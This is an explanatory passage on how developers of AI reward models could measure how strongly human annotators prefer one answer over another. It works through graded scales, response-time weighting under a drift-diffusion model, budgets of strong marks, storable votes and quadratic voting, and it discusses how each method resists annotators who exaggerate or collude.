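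If everyone exaggerates, a capped scale gives the majority result, as any other scale would. It can do better if some people answer honestly. In the Milan experiment on averaging, 44.4% of choices were at the extreme. If the same share of the sixty exaggerated, about 27 people, they would overturn B's lead when w is 2 but not when w is 4.

### How inflated grades show up

Too many top grades are the simplest warning sign of exaggeration. Xu and colleagues found that larger differences were rarer between basketball scores, between film ratings, and between GPT-4's ratings of AI answers. The amounts Whitfill and Slocum collected also had a single peak and few extreme values. If most annotators choose "much better", some may be exaggerating, but the answers may really be very different, or a contractor may have trained its staff to give firm verdicts.

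Inflation also makes high grades less informative. If annotators doubled the "significantly better" group by moving "slightly better" pairs into it, the Llama 2 reward model's accuracy on that group would fall from 80.7% to about 71%, close to the figure for "better". But using low accuracy to detect exaggeration can wrongly implicate an honest minority, because a reward model that has learned the majority's taste will also fail to predict the forty's sincere "much better" grades.

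A developer can test whether people exaggerate strategically by surveying one random group before a decision and another after it, when exaggeration can no longer change the result. If 55% of the first group and 40% of the second choose "much better", exaggeration is a likely explanation. With about ninety people in each group, that difference is twice its standard error. The developer should examine each side separately. In the running example, if A's sixty supporters had exaggerated, "much better" would be common among A's supporters before the decision and rare afterwards, while B's supporters would choose it both times.

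## Response times and limited budgets as sources of strength

Grades and stated payments rely on what annotators report about their own preferences. Developers can also estimate strength from how annotators behave. They can keep the forced choice and record how long it took, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Or they can let annotators claim strong preferences but limit the number of claims, so that each claim leaves fewer for other comparisons.

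### Why strong preferences produce fast choices

Psychologists commonly explain the timing of choices with the drift-diffusion model. As a person compares two answers, they notice points in favour of each. The model represents this evidence as a running total that starts at zero. The total fluctuates randomly but drifts towards the preferred answer at a speed v, which represents the strength of the preference. The person picks A when the total reaches an upper boundary, +b, and B when it reaches a lower one, −b. A more cautious person has a larger b.

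The chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a β of 2b. The average time follows from distance and speed. The total ends b units towards the preferred answer or b units away from it, and it covers v units of distance per unit of time on average, so

average time = (b/v) × (chance of picking the preferred answer − chance of picking the other)

In the table, b is 1/2, which makes β equal to 1 as in the running example, and an indifferent person takes 10 seconds on average.

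| Strength of preference | Chance of picking the preferred answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 s |
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 s |
| 2 | 88% | 7.6 s |
| 4 | 98% | 4.8 s |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2.5 s |

When the strength of a preference rises from 4 to 8, choice frequencies barely change, but the average response time almost halves. For weak preferences, choices are more informative than response times.

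### Average strength from one timed answer per person

Pooled choices alone can't identify average utility when people differ. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and times together can, even if each anonymous annotator answers only once. Their method counts a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the time t, and averages the results:

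estimated average gap = average of (choice × w(t))

The full formula for the weight w(t) is a ratio of two infinite series, but for fast answers it is very close to b/t − 1/b. The weights below use the same boundary and time scale as before.

| Time taken | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 18 |
| 2 s | 8 |
| 5 s | 2.0 |
| 10 s | 0.31 |
| 20 s | 0.008 |

These weights make each person's expected contribution equal to their v. In the model, a person's response time doesn't depend on which answer they choose, so the expected contribution is the average choice multiplied by the average weight. For each of the sixty who prefer A by 1 unit, that is 0.462 × 2.164, or 1. For each of the forty who prefer B by 4 units, it is −0.964 × 4.149, or −4. The average over all hundred is −1, which is the true gap, and calculating it doesn't require knowing who gave which answer.

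The developer has to weight each answer before averaging. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also combines choices with times, but assumes that several annotators with identical preferences represent each type of person. The developer can find v for such a group by dividing the average choice by the average time and multiplying by b. If the developer does the same calculation for the sixty and the forty together, the result is −0.29 instead of −1.

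Response times can also distinguish populations whose choices split the same way. In the earlier population, where 67.6% prefer A by 1 and the rest prefer B by 4, choices split evenly, but choices of A would take 9.2 seconds on average and choices of B 6.4. If everyone were indifferent, choices would also split evenly, but either choice would take 10 seconds. The side whose choices are faster has the stronger preferences.

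Timing answers can also reduce the number needed. In the running example, a developer who knows b needs about 80 timed answers to put B ahead by two standard errors, compared with about 340 untimed ones. Echenique and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the distortion falls to 1 if people's values are weighted sums of known features, compared with at least 2.07 for single untimed choices when β is 4.

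Developers don't know the boundary b in advance, but they can estimate it from the fastest answers. Even when a preference is strong, the running total takes some time to reach the boundary, so very fast answers are rarer when the boundary is farther away. The method averages exp(−λt) over the response times t. When λ is large, this quantity is close to zero for all but the fastest answers. Raising λ makes the estimate less sensitive to differences in preference, but fewer answers then contribute much to it. Echenique and colleagues therefore let λ grow slowly with the size of the dataset, and combine two values of λ to cancel the largest remaining error.

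### Tests of response times

In simulations, the error of this method kept shrinking as the number of answers grew to a million, while the error of a method that used only choices levelled off. The choice-only method was not far wrong, because the simulated people had mild preferences. In one simulation, the true average gap was 0.25, and the set-up implies that the choice-only estimate settles at about 0.22. The researchers gave the choice-only method the true boundary, while their own method had to estimate it.

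They then tested how well both methods could recover the average weight people put on money and on delay. The data were 13,793 choices by 98 people, who had chosen between a smaller amount of money today and $10 after a delay of one day to one year. They estimated the two weights for each person from about 140 choices and averaged them across people. They then checked how close each method came to these averages using anonymous samples of up to 5,000 choices.

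They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. The timed method reached about 0.998, an error of about 3.6 degrees, while the choice-only method levelled off at 0.993–0.994, an error of 6 to 7 degrees. The improvement is real but small, and the test involved two simple features that people could take in at a glance. Chatbot answers take much longer to read, and people may disagree about many more of their qualities.

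The evidence from actual AI feedback is less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues tried response times as well as grades when they trained reward models on MultiPref. With simulated times, their method matched plain Bradley–Terry training using 61–83% as much data. With the real times, it performed poorly, and they concluded that the times were not a useful signal of strength in this dataset. The annotators had also graded and justified their choices, which may have lengthened the times for reasons unrelated to preference.

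### When people work or read at different speeds

Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same boundary. If boundaries differ, their estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the group, and more cautious people lose influence. Suppose most annotators have a boundary of 1/2, but one who prefers A by 1 unit has a boundary of 1. This person takes about 30 seconds on average instead of 9. Because the method treats the extra time as a sign of weak preference, they contribute about 0.12 to the total instead of 1.

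Developers can estimate separate boundaries for identifiable groups, such as people using different annotation tools, but not for every individual if each gives only one answer. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid this problem by never comparing one person's times with another's, but then developers can't use the times to tell whether the forty care more than the sixty. When annotators in their simulations worked at different speeds, applying one fixed formula to everybody's times did worse than ignoring the times.

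Reading time causes a similar problem. If someone reads for five seconds and then takes five more to decide, the developer records 10 seconds, and the weight falls from 2.0 to 0.31. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate and subtract the reading time if it is the same for every answer. They leave varying reading times to future work, though they suggest that a developer could include answer length as a feature. The variation is a serious obstacle because chatbot answers can be one line or several pages long, and people read at different speeds.

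### Answering fast on purpose

The drift-diffusion model assumes that people answer as soon as they have enough evidence. It does not account for people who answer faster to make their preferences look stronger. No experiment described here tests whether annotators would do this to gain influence, but the formula shows how much influence they could gain.

In the running example, honest answers from all hundred annotators add up to −100 on average. If one of the sixty who prefer A clicks on it after one second, that person's contribution rises from an average of 1 to 18. Six people doing this would overturn B's lead, whereas 26 had to exaggerate when the developer asked for scores from −5 to +5. If everyone clicked after one second, the total would be 18 × (60 − 40), or 360, and A would win because more people prefer it.

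Fast clicks would also lower the estimated boundary, which would make honest answers count for even less. If the estimate fell from 1/2 to 1/4, an honest five-second answer would have a weight of about 0.015 instead of 2.0, while a one-second click would still have a weight of 6.

A minimum time would limit the damage, but it would also remove honest answers from people with strong preferences. In the model, a five-second minimum would exclude about 64% of the honest answers from the forty and 34% of those from the sixty. Developers could instead cap the weights, but that would again understate the strongest preferences. Keeping the timing rule secret may help for a while, but annotators who are paid per comparison have a reason to hurry regardless of their preferences.

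### Three strong marks for ten comparisons

A budget discourages exaggeration because annotators who mark one choice as strong have fewer marks left for the others. Suppose each annotator answers ten comparisons and has to mark three of their choices as strong. A marked choice counts as 4 and an unmarked one as 1. In one comparison, sixty annotators prefer A, the answer with the joke, by only 1 unit, but each has a preference of strength 4 on three other comparisons. The other forty choose B and mark that choice as strong. If the sixty use their marks where they care most, B wins by 160 to 60.

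One of the sixty annotators could move a mark to the joke comparison, which would add 3 points to A but take away 3 points on a comparison that matters four times as much to them. If 3 points have a 2% chance of changing either result, the expected gain is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 units and the expected loss is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. With an ordinary score, the annotator would have gained the 0.02 without losing anything.

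This works only if annotators have about the same chance of changing each result. If they know that the joke comparison is close, and 3 extra points have a 10% chance of changing it, the expected gain rises to 0.10 and they benefit from moving the mark. Annotators use their marks where the strength of their preference multiplied by the chance of changing the result is greatest. Developers can make these chances harder to guess by not publishing running totals.

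A budget shows which of a person's own preferences are strongest, but not whether one person cares more than another overall. Suppose all ten comparisons involve jokes about the forty's faith, and the forty feel four times as strongly as the sixty about every one. They still get only three marks each. If everyone spreads their marks evenly, the average choice counts as 1.9, and A's side wins all ten comparisons by 114 to 76. The forty could win three comparisons by all marking the same three, but only if the sixty don't change their marks in response. Mixing topics in each batch lets people save their marks for the ones that matter most to them.

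### Linking many decisions

Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem rules out a fully efficient and honest method for a single decision, apart from dictatorship. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) show in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that a method can come close when there are many decisions. Their rule requires each person's reports to match the known frequencies of different preferences. If people feel strongly about 30% of comparisons, each person must report a strong preference on 30% of them. The rule also sets the frequency of every other kind of report, including how often a person prefers each side. The developer then treats the reports as honest and applies the most efficient rule to each decision.

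"Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions" proves that the loss from people's private interests becomes negligible as the number of linked decisions grows. Each person has a budget that limits how often they can report each preference, and they do best by meeting it as truthfully as possible. Every equilibrium approaches the intended level of utility. The rule doesn't need payments, and groups can't manipulate it by coordinating their reports.

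When there are few comparisons, people with a fixed budget of strong preferences often have to misreport how strongly they feel. Suppose an annotator must mark exactly three out of ten preferences as strong, and has a 30% chance of feeling strongly about each comparison, independently of the others. The chance of feeling strongly about exactly three is only 27%. On average, the annotator has to misreport the strength of 1.1 preferences out of 10, or 11%. With the same 30% budget, this share falls to 3.7% for 100 comparisons and 1.2% for 1,000.

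People may also tell more lies than the budget requires. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, describe a person who faces three decisions among the same options a, b and c. The person must report each option as their favourite exactly once, but their true favourites are a, a and b. They could lie once by reporting a, c and b. But if c would be terrible on the second decision, they may prefer to report a, b and c, which takes two lies. For example, suppose they always value their favourite at 10. When their favourite is a, they value b at 8 and c at 0, and when it is b, they value c at 7. One lie then gives a total of 20, and two lies give 25.

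The original proof did not cover such cases. Ball and colleagues correct it by allowing more lies per person, and show that the share of false reports still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

However, the frequencies have to be right. If the developer assumes that people feel strongly about 30% of comparisons but the true figure is 50%, at least 20% of reports will be wrong in the long run, even after people answer many comparisons. The theorem also assumes that a person's preferences on different decisions are independent. Someone offended by one religious joke will probably dislike the next one too, so their number of strong preferences can differ widely from the average. A developer would have to budget by topic or combine largely unrelated topics.

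### Storable votes

Storable votes need less prior knowledge. Each person gets a stock of votes and chooses how many to cast on each of a series of yes-or-no decisions. With ten votes for ten comparisons, each of the forty could skip a comparison they barely care about and cast two votes for B on the joke comparison. If the sixty cast one vote each, B wins by 80 to 60. The sixty can respond by casting two votes each, but each then has one fewer vote for the other comparisons.

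In theory, people should cast more votes when they care more, but the exact number is hard to work out because it depends on how many votes they have left, which decisions are still to come and what others will do. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested whether this complexity would ruin the result. Participants did cast more votes when they cared more, though not the numbers they should have cast in theory. The overall benefit was still very close to the prediction.

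Storable votes could particularly help a group that would otherwise lose every vote. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, in *Minorities and storable votes*, show that such a minority can sometimes win by saving its votes for the issues that matter most to it, though the majority can still usually outvote it.

In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) estimated the effect of a simpler version, in which each voter gets one bonus vote to use across several contests. They used voters' responses to reconstruct how strongly people felt, then simulated the results with and without the bonus vote. When minority preferences were particularly intense, the minority won at least one contest with a probability of only 15–30%, but when it did, total utility rose with a probability of 85–95%. When both sides felt equally strongly, the benefit was smaller and less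 consistent, but positive on balance.

### Quadratic voting

If every extra vote costs the same and is equally likely to decide the result, a person should spend their whole budget on the one decision they care about most. Quadratic voting prevents this by making each extra vote on a decision cost more than the last. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 in total, three cost 9, and n cost n².

Suppose an annotator has 100 credits for ten comparisons, with a preference of strength 4 on one and strength 1 on each of the other nine. The next vote on a comparison costs roughly twice the number of votes already cast there. The annotator should therefore add votes to each comparison until the cost of another is proportional to the strength of the preference, which makes the number of votes proportional to strength too. The annotator casts 8 votes on the important comparison, for 64 credits, and 2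 on each of the others, for the remaining 36.

If the joke comparison is the important one for each of the forty and a minor one for each of the sixty, A gets 60 × 2 = 120 votes and B gets 40 × 8 = 320. The votes per person, 8 and 2, have the same 4-to-1 ratio as the strengths of their preferences. One of the sixty could cast 8 votes for A instead, but would then have only 36 credits left for everything else. If each vote has the same small chance of deciding a result, this reduces the annotator's expected gain from voting by 25%, even if they spend the remaining credits as well as possible.

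Like the strong marks, quadratic votes measure only how strong a person's preferences are relative to each other when everyone has the same number of credits. If one person feels four times as strongly as another about all ten comparisons, both would cast the same votes.

Quadratic voting is also vulnerable to collusion. Eight votes from one person use 64 credits, but four votes from each of two people use only 32 in total. Two annotators with different priorities can both gain by voting for each other's, and one person with two accounts can get the same advantage without a partner. The developer therefore has to check identities and make it hard for annotators to confirm how their partners voted.

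### Using budgets for AI feedback

These theorems and experiments concern general decisions and elections, so a developer would have to adapt the methods to AI feedback. One obstacle is that the developer would have to track each person's budget across comparisons. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that AI preference datasets typically omit annotators' identities, so there may be only one bit of feedback per person. The annotation tool could enforce the budget during a session and save only the choices and marks, but each person would have to answer more than one comparison.

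Training a reward model also weakens the trade-off. In an election, a vote on one decision doesn't affect the others, but a reward model applies what it learns from one comparison to similar answers. If four of an annotator's ten comparisons involve jokes, a strong mark on one could change how the chatbot handles all four. The annotator could then put strong marks on the comparisons that would change the reward model most, rather than on the choices that matter most to them. A developer could reduce this incentive by setting a separate budget for each type of preference, such as humour or detail, but would then lose information about which type matters more.

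### Choosing whom to ask

Developers can also decide whose preferences deserve more attention, instead of asking annotators to show how strongly they feel. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who uses an AI model to predict people's choices from their profiles and has the budget to collect only some of the real answers. The developer starts with the people whose answers should help most, based on three factors: how wrong the model's prediction for each person probably is, how much priority the developer gives that person, and how badly the current data represent that person's preferences.

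In one setting, the researchers doubled the priority of a chosen tenth of the population. They also gave extra weight to people whom the data represented badly. Their formula gives someone with an accuracy score of 0.77 about 26% more weight than someone with a score of 0.82. With real answers for 20% of comparisons, the method achieved 75–86% of the average improvement from replacing every prediction with a real answer, compared with 50–59% for the strongest competing method.

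Giving one group priority can leave fewer questions for others. When the researchers doubled the chosen group's priority without giving extra weight to poorly represented people, that group received more than a third of the questions. Its accuracy score rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but the average for the whole population fell.

The main tests used synthetic profiles with generated preferences and looked up stored answers instead of asking anyone. The method chose all its questions before seeing any of these answers, so nobody could attract more questions by answering strategically.

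But the method makes each person's recorded choices more accurate without measuring how much they care, so even perfect data would contain sixty votes for A and forty for B. Giving the forty priority wouldn't change that split, because everyone's comparisons stay in the dataset whether the answers are real or predicted.
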